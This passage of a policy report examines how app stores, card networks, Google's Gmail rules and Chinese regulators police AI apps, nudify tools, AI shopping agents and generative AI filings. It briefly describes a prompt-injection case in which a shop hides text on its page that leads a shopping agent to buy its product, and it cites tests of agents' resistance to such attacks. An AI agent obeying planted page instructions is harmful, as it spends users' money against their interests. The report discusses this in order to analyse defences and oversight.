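The rules Google sets for its own use of Gmail data add to the doubt. A 2018 post by Wen banned outside apps from using the content of email to personalise ads and assured Gmail users that Google did not do so either. In October 2026 Google exempted data that users connect to its AI search features from its pledge to keep Gmail out of ad targeting, as Mehrotra (2026) describes in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads*. Users can opt out but then lose some of Google's personalised AI features. Outside developers still can't use Gmail data for advertising, even with the user's consent.

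Google could have used outside assessors, such as the firms already approved under CASA, to separate its security rules from its competitive ones. It could let an agent keep using the REST APIs if an assessor confirmed that the agent asks before sending mail, resists a set of prompt injection attacks and deletes its indexes on time. These tests would cost more than a $675 check, and passing them wouldn't guarantee that an agent resists new kinds of attack. Google's servers can also block an unconfirmed message every time, which a yearly certificate can't do. But developers would have a second way to prove that their agents are safe, run by someone other than a competitor. The Addendum leaves Google alone to decide whether to offer this option, although the European Union places some duties on large platforms.

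## App store review of AI apps by Apple and Google

Apple and Google decide for themselves which apps their stores carry, just as Google alone decides which AI agents may open a Gmail mailbox. Both companies rely on their own review and on what developers declare about their apps, without an outside assessor.

Apple controls app distribution more tightly than Google does. As of April 2026, Apple let people install iPhone apps from outside its App Store only in the European Union and Japan. Elsewhere, a developer whom Apple rejected could reach iPhone users only through a website. Android users can also install apps from websites and rival stores, though Google has begun to tighten its control over those apps.

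### From submission to appeal

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to provide a demo account or demo mode if the app has a login, keep their servers running during the review, and include notes explaining any feature a reviewer might miss. The app's age rating is based on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire, which Apple tells developers to answer honestly.

According to Apple, experts review every app and software scans each one for malware. The reviewers apply guidelines on safety, performance, business, design and law. Some are precise, such as a limit of 30 characters on an app's name. Others depend almost entirely on the reviewer's judgment. Apple rejects any content it believes is "over the line", and describes that line by borrowing a Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity, "I'll know it when I see it".

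If Apple rejects an app, the developer can fix the fault and resubmit, or appeal to the App Review Board, which is part of Apple. Apple can also remove an app already in the App Store. Its heaviest penalty is to terminate the developer's account, which removes all of that developer's apps.

Apple relies on outsiders' judgement for some medical apps. A drug dosage calculator must come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, pharmacy or similar body, or have the approval of the FDA or a foreign equivalent. A start-up with an AI model that calculates doses would therefore probably need a regulator's approval. The rule is less clear about a general chatbot that answers a question about doses, so the reviewer would have to decide whether it applies.

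App review suits ordinary software better than AI apps. A tip calculator works the same way after approval as it did during review. An AI app usually sends the user's request to a model on a server, and the developer can replace the model or its instructions without submitting anything to Apple. Apple requires developers to describe all new features and product changes "with specificity", but a developer might reasonably think that switching to a newer model without changing the interface does not add a new feature.

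### Consent before an outside AI company gets the data

Apple made nine changes to its guidelines in November 2025, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. One added AI to an existing privacy rule, guideline 5.1.2(i), which already required apps to disclose that they shared personal data with third parties and to get permission. Cult of Mac quotes the new wording, which requires apps to disclose sharing "including with third-party AI, and obtain explicit permission before doing so".

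A diary app that sends entries to another company's model to summarise them must therefore tell the user and ask permission first. If the model runs on the phone, the rule does not apply because no data leaves the device. The rule also appears not to cover developers that run their own models on their own servers, since no third party is involved, although the privacy risk may be just as great.

Apple enforces this rule. *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes repeated rejections of an app with an optional AI feature. Apple's message said the app did not clearly explain what data it sent, identify the recipient and ask permission before sharing. The developer made several changes but kept receiving the same message. A reviewer can check for a consent screen in a minute, which probably helps explain why Apple enforces this rule more reliably than its rules on what an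 AI model produces.

Google added a similar requirement for Android apps in July 2026, according to *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide by the software-testing company QAwerk.

### AI-made intimate images and hidden features

On October 16, 2026, Apple changed two guidelines to deal with "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. Apple had always banned pornographic apps, and it presented the changes as a clarification.

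The first change concerns guideline 1.2, on content that users create. In Apple's *Strengthening App Review Guidelines against nonconsensual intimate imagery and bait-and-switch apps*, the company describes such images, including those made with AI, as content that apps must "proactively prevent and remove from their platforms". Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, compared this summary with the guideline itself and found that they don't quite match. The guideline lists nonconsensual intimate images among the "particular challenges" of apps where users create content, and it now names "AI content creation apps" as one type. It then requires the same four safeguards as before:

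- a filter that stops objectionable material before users can post it
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- a way to block abusive users
- published contact details

These safeguards were designed for social networks, where the victim is often a user too, and they fit image generators badly. A woman whose colleague uploads her photograph to a nudify app may never have heard of the app, so she won't find its report button, and blocking the colleague inside the app does nothing for her. Of the four safeguards, only the filter could prevent the image from being made, and the guideline sets no standard for how well it must work.

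Apple added graduated penalties in June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). If Apple finds forbidden content, it asks the developer to remove it and provide a plan for complying better. Depending on the answer, Apple may take the app down until the developer can show improvement. For "egregious or repeated" behaviour, Apple can immediately remove the app and expel the developer.

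The second change created guideline 2.5.19, which bans apps that behave one way during review and another way after approval. Apple already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" in an older guideline. The penalty is removal of the app and expulsion from the developer programme.

Apple checks iPhone apps that Europeans install from outside its App Store against only some of its guidelines. In the April 2026 version, these included the ban on hidden features but not the rules on pornography and user-created content. An app that openly made sexual images could therefore have passed these checks, though European law might still forbid it. In October Apple extended the checks to cover apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children, which it will now block everywhere.

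### The declaration on romantic companions

Apple's new age-rating question about dating also covers AI companions. Apple gives a minimum rating of 18+ to any app with "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Every developer must answer the question by January 12, 2027.

The wording clearly covers an app that sells an AI girlfriend but seems to exclude a companion that offers only friendship. General assistants are harder to classify because many will play a romantic partner if a user keeps asking. The developer of a homework helper could honestly declare that it has no such feature, and a teenager could still get it to play that role.

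An 18+ rating protects children only if a parent or the store acts on it, and some governments now require stores to check users' ages. The rating doesn't protect the people whom companions imitate. According to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*, researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University counted almost 500 AI companion apps in the stores and warned that many do too little to stop users from creating companions that copy real people without their consent. The apps mostly rely on complaints from the people affected.

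### Google Play tests the model

Google Play also bans apps that create or spread sexual images of people without their consent. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, August 2026) explains how Google enforces this ban. Aquino runs trust and safety for Google Play, Android and Chrome.

Google tests AI apps repeatedly, both before and after approval. Developers must give reviewers full access to every AI feature, including those behind a paywall or available only in some countries. Otherwise an app could show reviewers a harmless free version and sell a harmful one. Google also advises developers to keep records of their own tests, such as proof that the model refuses requests to undress someone in a photograph. Developers should add their own filters for inputs and outputs rather than rely only on the model's built-in refusals.

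Google's review comes closer to testing how an AI model behaves than anything in CASA or Microsoft's Section K, because Google's reviewers type requests into the app and look at the results. But they do this for only one kind of harm, and Google doesn't publish how many requests they try or how many failures it tolerates, so a developer can't tell in advance whether a filter that works 95% of the time would pass.

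The strictest part of the guidance concerns advertising. Google holds developers responsible for ads for their apps on any platform, including ads by authorised third parties. If an app is advertised as able to undress people, Google acts against it "even if an app does not have these capabilities". A developer can therefore lose its place on Google Play because its marketing agency made such a claim on Instagram, even if the app would otherwise pass review.

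The rule makes enforcement much easier, though it may seem harsh, because a developer that hides a feature from reviewers still has to show its ads to customers. It also covers apps that attract users with a promise of abuse and then sell them something else, a practice that increases demand for apps that do enable abuse. Apps that Google removes for this kind of content also lose access to its advertising and payment systems.

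### What investigators found on sale

Outside investigators have tested both stores several times in 2026. In January the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an advocacy group that investigates technology companies, published *Broken Promises*. TTP had found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Both companies already banned such apps.

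TTP searched again for its April report, *Dangerous by Design*. The analytics firm AppMagic estimates that the apps TTP found had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, puts the number of apps at around 38, an average of nearly 13 million downloads each. The list must therefore include popular photo editors that most people use for other things, so the download figure does not measure abuse.

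Of the apps TTP found, 31 were rated suitable for minors. The stores had also promoted some of the apps. 404 Media reported that an ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of TTP's App Store searches, and that Google showed a carousel of ads for some of the most explicit apps. Four months later, Google told developers that it would punish them for advertising nudify features anywhere.

After journalists asked about the April report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. In July San Francisco officials demanded the removal of nudify apps. They asked Apple to remove eight, according to AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026). The city had already sued the operators of several nudify websites in 2024. App developers can be hard to find and easy to replace,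 but Apple is based about an hour's drive from San Francisco. The city used Apple as a private chokepoint, much as the police and trademark owners in Tusikov's research used payment companies.

The most careful test covered face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another's body and are mostly advertised as a way to joke with friends. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 of them by hand, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. They could make nonconsensual nudes with 109 of the apps, or 70%. Another 16 blocked some attempts, and the other 30 blocked all of them.

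This result is awkward for Apple and Google because the researchers used the apps as any customer would, and a reviewer who did the same would have caught most of them. Either the reviewers did not try this, or they did not think that a face-swap app with a weak filter broke the rules. Google published its guidance on repeated testing two months later, so repeating the study would be a good way to measure whether that testing works.

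### The apps that changed after approval

Some developers deceive reviewers. In November 2026, WIRED described a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). According to WIRED, the apps claimed to be everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaches, but some users who installed them found a tool for making explicit images from uploaded photographs, including scenes of sexual violence. They could pay through Apple's and Google's own payment systems. The network seems to have been publishing apps for about a year.

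Much of the evidence came from AI Forensics, a non-profit research group. It linked 444 apps to the network, though not all were available at the same time. Lin (2026) reported for the Taiwanese site yam News that 27 were still on Google Play and 21 in the App Store on September 11, 2026. AI Forensics also searched a public database of ads on Meta's platforms and found more than 84,000 since January that fitted the network's pattern.

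Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it a list of domains, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Apple said that the apps followed the rules when it reviewed them and that the developers later changed the web content the apps loaded. Before WIRED contacted it, Google had removed most of the apps it carried. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the domains and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

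Tsai, who develops Mac software, argues that review cannot defend against this tactic and that Apple can only punish the deception afterwards. He points out that Apple responded by strengthening its rules, even though it admitted that they already banned such apps. He is right that a single inspection before launch will miss a feature that appears later. But Apple could have punished the deception much sooner than it did. AI Forensics traced the network through website settings and public ads, without the records that Apple holds on every developer. Repeated testing of the kind Google describes, combined with regular searches of public ad databases, would probably have found some of these apps within weeks.

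Apple reported that in the previous year it had stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and terminated over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals suggest a large effort, but they cover every kind of fraud and count only what Apple caught, so they don't measure the share of harmful apps that gets through.

The stores also earn money from the apps they are supposed to police. Apple's standard commission on digital sales is 30%. If the $122 million in TTP's April report is what customers paid, and both stores took 30%, they earned about $37 million over the apps' lifetimes. That is tiny for companies of this size, so greed is a weak explanation for the failures. A more likely explanation is that the victims are not the stores' customers and have no contract with them, so the pressure has to come from journalists, campaigners and city officials.

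### Grok stayed in the stores

The most prominent tool for making such images in early 2026 was Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, rather than a disguised app. Grok is available both as its own app and inside Musk's social network, X. Around the turn of the year, X users discovered that it would undress women in photographs posted there. At the peak, they made an estimated 6,700 such images an hour. The company later limited the function to paying users.

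Neither store appears to have removed Grok or X. Engadget noted that both still offered Grok when TTP published its January report. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) recounts an April MacRumors report that Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok. MacRumors also suspected that Apple changed its rules in October partly because of Grok.

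Removing X would have cut off a very large number of people who had never made such an image, whereas removing a single-purpose nudify app harms very few legitimate users. A private warning may also have achieved more than a removal, since xAI could fix the fault for everyone, including those who use Grok on the web. But Apple published neither the threat nor the conditions for lifting it, so nobody outside the two companies can judge whether xAI met them. A small developer with the same fault would have had much less bargaining power. In June, Apple put part of this treatment in writing for everyone by adding steps in which it asks for a plan before removing an app.

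### Developers who lose their accounts

Strict enforcement also affects developers who may have done nothing seriously wrong. In January 2026, Apple notified the maker of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, that it faced termination. The developer's post on Apple's forum, *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, quotes Apple's reason, that its submissions had repeatedly broken the guidelines "in an attempt to evade the review process". The case was before the App Review Board, and the developer was asking other forum users what else it could do. This is only the developer's account, and some developers who claim innocence have broken the rules.

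Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's App Review whom Tsai quotes, wrote the guidelines and "kept them gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers couldn't exploit the exact wording. He argues that this works only if the reviewer tells the developer what was wrong. Apple's termination letter over another AI photo app didn't identify any app, version, date or screenshot.

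According to Shoemaker, when he worked at Apple a separate fraud team issued these terminations, and only for real fraud such as fake payments or manipulated ratings. Since about the middle of 2026, he writes, App Review has issued them itself, apparently without oversight. Reviewers frustrated by a developer's repeated resubmissions can therefore also decide that the developer is dishonest. Shoemaker left Apple years ago and infers this from letters developers have shown him, so Apple may have internal checks he can't see.

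Vague rules cause particular trouble for AI photo apps. A reviewer who sees a single bad image cannot easily tell an honest developer whose filter fails on one request in fifty from a dishonest one who leaves the filter weak on purpose. An outside assessor could help by measuring and reporting how often the filter fails. The developer could then show the report to Apple, which would have to respond to it. Neither store offers developers that option.

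### Identity checks for Android apps outside the store

A developer whom Google removes from Google Play can still offer its app on a website or in another Android store. In August 2025 Google announced a plan to extend part of its control to these apps. Under the plan, developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps before people can install them in the normal way on certified Android devices, which include nearly all phones sold with Google's services. Google scheduled the requirement to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to reach other countries from 2027.

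Google compared the requirement to an identity check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. It verifies who the developer is but does not review what the app does, so a nudify app distributed through a website would pass if its developer had registered properly. Registration would still allow a victim's lawyer or the police to ask Google for the developer's name, and would make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new one. Shell companies weaken these benefits, because a company with genuine papers and unknown owners could pass the check.

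Some developers who distribute apps outside Google Play objected. F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free software, warned that the plan could end its work because it can't force the developers of its apps to register with Google. Others worried about developers who need to stay anonymous, such as those who write tools for dissidents. In November 2025 Google promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after clicking through warnings, along with a simpler account for students and hobbyists.

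The exception for experienced users keeps Android more open than the iPhone. An AI app that Google has refused can still reach people who are willing to ignore the warnings, but they are too small a minority to support a business that needs ordinary customers. If Google decided to judge what these apps do as well as who made them, it would already have a register of their developers and a way to block installation on most of the world's Android phones.

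## Card networks' rules for AI image services and shopping agents

A website that sells AI-generated images doesn't have to follow Apple's and Google's app rules, but it still needs a way to take payments. For most sites that means accepting Visa and Mastercard, whose rules on sexual content now cover AI-generated images. Both networks have also started to register AI agents that shop on people's behalf.

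### What a site with sexual content must document

Mastercard announced stricter rules for sellers of adult content in April 2021. Verdeschi's *Protecting our network, protecting you* (2021), written for the company, gave the spread of smartphones as the reason, since anyone with one could now upload a video. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) contains the detailed duties. A site where users upload or generate adult content must:

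- check a government identity document for each person who supplies content, and confirm that it belongs to them
- have a written agreement obliging suppliers to verify the age and identity of everyone shown, and to keep their written consent to appear and to be published
- review all uploads before publication
- resolve complaints within seven business days, and remove content if it can't establish that the person shown consented
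- send its bank a monthly report of flagged content and complaints

The site's acquiring bank registers it with Mastercard, and by doing so certifies that the site meets these requirements. A bank officer must also state, after a "diligent and good faith investigation", that the registration information is accurate. The bank earns money from the site, so it isn't neutral, but it also pays the penalty if it is wrong.

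Mastercard is stricter with online gambling in the United States. The gambling site's bank must supply a certificate from a qualified firm, independent of both the bank and the site, showing that the site's age and location checks work. This is private certification in the full sense, and it covers how a product performs. Mastercard has no equivalent requirement for adult sites or AI.

Serving these merchants has also become more expensive. Mastercard's *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025) introduced a $50,000 yearly licence for banks that serve any merchant in its high-risk categories, which include adult content, gambling and online pharmacies. A bank that won't pay has to drop all of these merchants. The licence fee applies in the United States and many other countries, but not in Europe. Mastercard also doubled the yearly registration fee to $1,000 per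 merchant and added charges of two cents per transaction and 0.1% of sales. A site with 50,000 sales of $20 a year, or $1 million in total, would generate $3,000 in registration and transaction charges, which is affordable. The licence is a bigger problem for small banks, because it costs $5,000 per merchant for a bank with ten high-risk merchants, compared with $50 for a bank with 1,000.

The American Civil Liberties Union and a coalition that included sex workers' groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the 2021 rules. ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that the rules are an unfair business practice that harms sex workers "with no demonstrable benefit". The benefit is hard to measure because a video that a site refuses to publish leaves no public trace. But the rules protect people filmed without consent, who had few other ways to make a site check for consent.

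### Images without a camera

These duties fit filmed people much better than generated ones. Nobody can consent on behalf of a person who doesn't exist, and a real actress shown in an AI picture almost certainly didn't consent to it. The February 2025 edition of Mastercard's manual doesn't mention AI, though its wording on users who "generate content" could cover people who make pictures on an image site and publish them there.

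Mastercard has since dealt with AI in a different rule, Rule 5.12.7, which forbids merchants to submit payments that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its brand. The June 2025 text bars material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", such as images of nonconsensual sex (Mastercard, 2025). A year later, the rule also covered images "generated by artificial intelligence or other algorithmic means" and included a new example, the "unauthorized synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness" (Mastercard, 2026).

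The new example also covers non-sexual images. A crude AI cartoon of a politician is an unauthorised synthetic likeness, and someone will find it patently offensive. American obscenity law protects work with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, but Mastercard's wording mentions only artistic value, so the cartoonist would have a better defence in court than under Mastercard's rules.

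Visa's rules are similar. Its *Combatting illegal activity* bans payments for content, including computer-generated content, that depicts nonconsensual sex or child sexual abuse. Adult sites must keep records of the age and consent of everyone shown and resolve complaints within five business days.

Visa also requires adult merchants to use a particular category code, a number that identifies the type of business taking the payment. Feebeck (2026) explains in *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates* that this code now covers AI-generated adult content. Merchants with the code face higher fees and closer scrutiny, and Visa requires banks to get separate approval before serving them. Visa may therefore treat a general image generator as a pornography site if it lets users make explicit pictures.

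### How Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai is a large American site where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them. Users pay with an on-site currency called Buzz. 404 Media has repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of others without their consent (*Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

In May 2025 the company that processed Civitai's card payments, which neither side has named, asked for changes. Civitai banned some kinds of adult content and tightened its rules on depicting real people, according to a second 404 Media report, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The changes did not satisfy the processor, and on May 20 Civitai told users that card payments would stop that Friday and urged them to buy Buzz or a yearly membership first. The processor then left a day early "without warning", according to Civitai's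 *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and cards again the next month.

Later in May, Civitai banned all content depicting real people. It told users that the ban was a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners", presumably firms that serve high-risk merchants, and that it had to finish the change that week.

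By October, Civitai had made Civitai Green, which allows only non-explicit images, a separate platform with its own Buzz and card payments (Civitai, 2025). The original site kept explicit images, which users could generate only with a different kind of Buzz. Civitai described Green as the one with "traditional payment options", so the explicit site probably still lacked ordinary card processing.

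In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted models and posts involving pornography or real celebrities and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai's ban on images of real people greatly helped the women whose faces people were using on the site, and a payment processor obtained it in a month after years of bad publicity had failed to. But the ban also covers harmless pictures, such as a portrait of a long-dead president or an image of someone who gave permission. A narrower rule would have required a way to check permission, and Civitai had only a week. The processor's demands never became public, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from a card network's rule, a bank's caution or the processor's own preferences.

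### What happened to the games on Steam and itch.io

The same question arose two months later over video games, and this time the companies argued publicly. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women, wrote an open letter to executives at PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other companies. The letter criticised them for allowing the sale of *No Mercy* and other games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse, according to *Mastercard denies pressuring game platforms, Valve tells a different story*.

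In mid-July Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned games that break the rules of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them. It removed some adult games. Soon after, itch.io, a smaller store used mostly by independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it audited them. By August it was restoring the free ones.

In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and said that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network".

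GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) quotes a different account that Valve, which owns Steam, gave to reporters. Valve said Mastercard had dealt with the payment processors and their banks but had not spoken to Valve directly, despite Valve's request. Valve said it told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to distribute any game it legally could, but they rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

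Both accounts can be true. Mastercard didn't need to evaluate any game, because its rule was already in the banks' contracts and the banks and processors could apply it themselves. Its claim to allow all lawful purchases is harder to defend, because Rule 5.12.7 bars illegal sales and, separately, sales of offensive material that Mastercard considers unacceptable. If the rule covered only illegal material, Valve's answer would have resolved the dispute.

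### How the rule gets stricter on the way down

Mastercard can charge a bank $200,000 for each merchant that breaks Rule 5.12.7. If the bank can prove that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, it may pay $2,500 a day instead. The bank's contract usually lets it recover the money from the merchant, as with the card security standard, but a small merchant may not be able to pay.

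If a bank keeps 0.5% of the sales of a merchant that sells $1 million a year, it earns $5,000 a year, and a single $200,000 penalty would equal 40 years of that income. The bank will refuse a merchant that probably follows the rules if the expected penalty is larger than the fee.

Mastercard also rewards speed. The 2025 manual allows these reductions, shown here as what the bank would pay of a $200,000 charge:

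| What happened | Bank using an approved monitoring firm | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| The bank or its monitor found the breach and ended it before Mastercard noticed | $0 | $0 |
| Mastercard found it, and it ended within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found it, and it continued longer | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A game can be removed in two days, but deciding whether it has serious artistic value takes longer, and a bank that takes that time could lose $150,000.

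Monitoring firms can apply stricter standards than the card networks' published rules. LegitScript, which also certifies online pharmacies, reports merchants to banks and processors for fictional content that imitates the worst illegal material. Feebeck writes that LegitScript marks merchants selling mainly such content as noncompliant with Visa's programme. Visa's public summary bans depictions of nonconsensual sex, including computer-generated ones, but doesn't cover how to treat drawn or written stories. A processor may therefore receive a report of a violation that Visa itself might not have found.

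Mastercard has been making this monitoring stricter. LegitScript's *Navigating Changes to Mastercard's Merchant Monitoring Program* (2025) lists two new requirements: a scan of the merchant's website before its first payment and monitoring of members-only areas. LegitScript says its own scan takes minutes. Such a scan can find images that an AI site displays but not those it would generate on request, so a site with an empty gallery and an unfiltered generator might pass.

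The platform, as the last company in the chain, widens the rule further. Patreon's *Payment Processors' Adult/18+ Requirements* states that the company must verify the identity of anyone whose page includes even one work with nudity. That would seem to include an illustrator with a single nude drawing, though Mastercard wrote the original rule about sites with filmed people. Creators can avoid the check by removing the work, and many will find that easier. A rule that Mastercard describes as a defence against illegal content can therefore lead to the removal of a legal drawing without anyone having to decide that the drawing was unacceptable.

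### Registering an agent that shops

Card networks used to assume that a person was doing the buying. If someone asks an AI agent to find and buy running shoes, the shop can't easily distinguish the agent from a bot testing stolen card numbers.

Mastercard's answer is a programme called Agent Pay, which it announced in 2025. AI agents must be registered and verified before they can make payments through it, according to the launch announcement carried by FF News. Once an agent is registered, a purchase works roughly like this:

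1. The user links a card, and Mastercard replaces its number with a token, a substitute number restricted to particular uses.
2. The agent visits a shop's website and identifies itself with a cryptographic signature. Mastercard suggests that shops check signatures through the network company that delivers their web pages, so they don't have to write new software.
3. The agent enters a one-off code, formatted like ordinary card details, into the shop's usual checkout form.
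4. Mastercard keeps a record of which agent made which purchase.

In June 2026 Mastercard (2026) announced a version for payments between machines, in which an organisation sets spending limits that the software enforces. CardRates compares Mastercard's system with a similar one from Visa, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which also uses signatures to let a shop recognise an approved agent.

The company behind the agent may need Mastercard's approval as well. Under the 2026 rules, a company that stores shoppers' cards in a digital wallet and passes them to shops at checkout must pass a yearly on-site assessment by an approved outside assessor against the payment card security standard, and must have its systems scanned every quarter. An AI company whose assistant keeps its users' cards this way would therefore need a private certificate, but one about how it protects card data. Mastercard can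 refuse or suspend a wallet's use of tokens at its sole discretion, and only its own Chief Franchise Officer can review the decision.

### What the check leaves out

Registration shows whether the agent is the one it claims to be and whether the user authorised it to pay. A thief can't easily pose as a registered agent, and a spending limit caps the loss if something goes wrong.

An agent can pass the card networks' checks and still shop badly. Suppose a user asks for a good blender and sets a limit of $100. A dishonest shop hides text on its page telling AI agents that its $95 blender is the best on the market, and the agent buys it. The purchase passes because the signature is valid, the user gave permission, and the price is under the limit. An agent that steers users towards shops that pay its developer a commission would pass too.

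Mastercard's rules require wallets and checkout services to be tested, mostly for technical compatibility with its systems. The card security council's advice to test AI systems against hostile instructions would be much more relevant to the blender example, but it's voluntary.

AI agents also don't generally have to register to pay by card. The rule that "only registered agents can transact", from Mastercard documentation quoted in PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, applies to Agent Pay. The 2026 rulebook likewise applies the Agent Pay standards to companies that take part in the programme. An agent that operates a web browser and types in its user's card number can still buy things without registering, and to the network the payment looks like any other online purchase.

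If enough large shops turned away unsigned agents, developers would have to register to have a useful product. Mastercard promotes its framework partly as a way to block untrusted traffic. Google is imposing a requirement directly for Gmail, where using its servers becomes a contractual duty in February 2027. The card networks have so far left the choice to shops, which lose a sale each time they block a legitimate agent.

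### The fair-banking order

On August 7, 2025, a week after Mastercard's statement about games, Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It directed federal regulators to act against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes refusing or restricting financial services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the provider disfavours for political reasons. The order also told regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to criticise banks, and to look for past cases of debanking and penalise them where appropriate.

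In October 2025 two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule to stop their examiners from pressing banks to drop customers over reputation. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to several lawful industries, including oil, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment.

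Adult entertainment is the closest any of this comes to AI image services. The order doesn't mention AI, so an AI company would have to rely on its general protection for lawful business. Civitai could argue that most of its explicit pictures were legal, but its processor could cite the risk of fraud, lawsuits or a $200,000 charge from Mastercard, none of which is a political reason. The order wouldn't help a nudify service, since publishing intimate AI images of real people without their consent has been a federal crime since May 2025.

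The order's main weakness here is that it focuses on banks and their regulators. Bank examiners may no longer be able to object to a customer because of the risk to the bank's reputation, but Mastercard can still penalise the bank under Rule 5.12.7 for serving a merchant who might damage Mastercard's own reputation.

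## Laws that make app stores check for state permission or a user's age

The American fair-banking order tells financial companies not to turn away lawful customers, but other laws require private companies to refuse people. China requires app stores to check an AI app's paperwork and labels, and four American states have passed laws requiring stores to check their customers' ages. In both cases the store enforces a rule written by the state.

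### Who must file in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued rules on generative AI in July 2023. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not companies' internal tools. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), a provider must file with its local cyberspace authority if its service has "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", a description broad enough to cover most chatbots.

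*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement, under which a provider files its algorithm with the CAC in Beijing and its generative AI service with the provincial office. The algorithm filing is the older of the two and comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 and rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023 (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

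In China, an app that merely calls another company's filed model needs only to register with the local regulator. But every mobile app there, with or without AI, must also file with the industry ministry. Winston & Strawn's *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023) calls this a "pseudo-approval process". Developers file through an internet provider or an app store, and companies that host unfiled apps may face penalties, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. A start-up that builds a homework chatbot app on Alibaba's model must therefore at least register the AI and file the app.

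The CAC's figures, which Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert report, show how quickly the system has grown:

| Date | Generative AI services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| July 2025 | more than 490 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |

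Another 481 apps had registered by February 2026. The regulator names the services that complete the process but not those it turns down, so the figures don't show how hard it is to pass.

In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven services running on the phone itself had completed filing, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. Google's mailbox assessment exempts programs that run on the device, but China's regulator is concerned with what the model produces, wherever the model runs.

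### What the security assessment measures

A provider submits a security assessment with its filing. The national cybersecurity standards committee published the criteria in February 2024 as the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document set these minimum tests:

| What the tester examines | Sample | Pass mark |
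|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

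The last test in the table stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every awkward question. The model should answer certain questions, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A model would therefore fail if it avoided Chinese history altogether or often discussed it in ways the state forbids.

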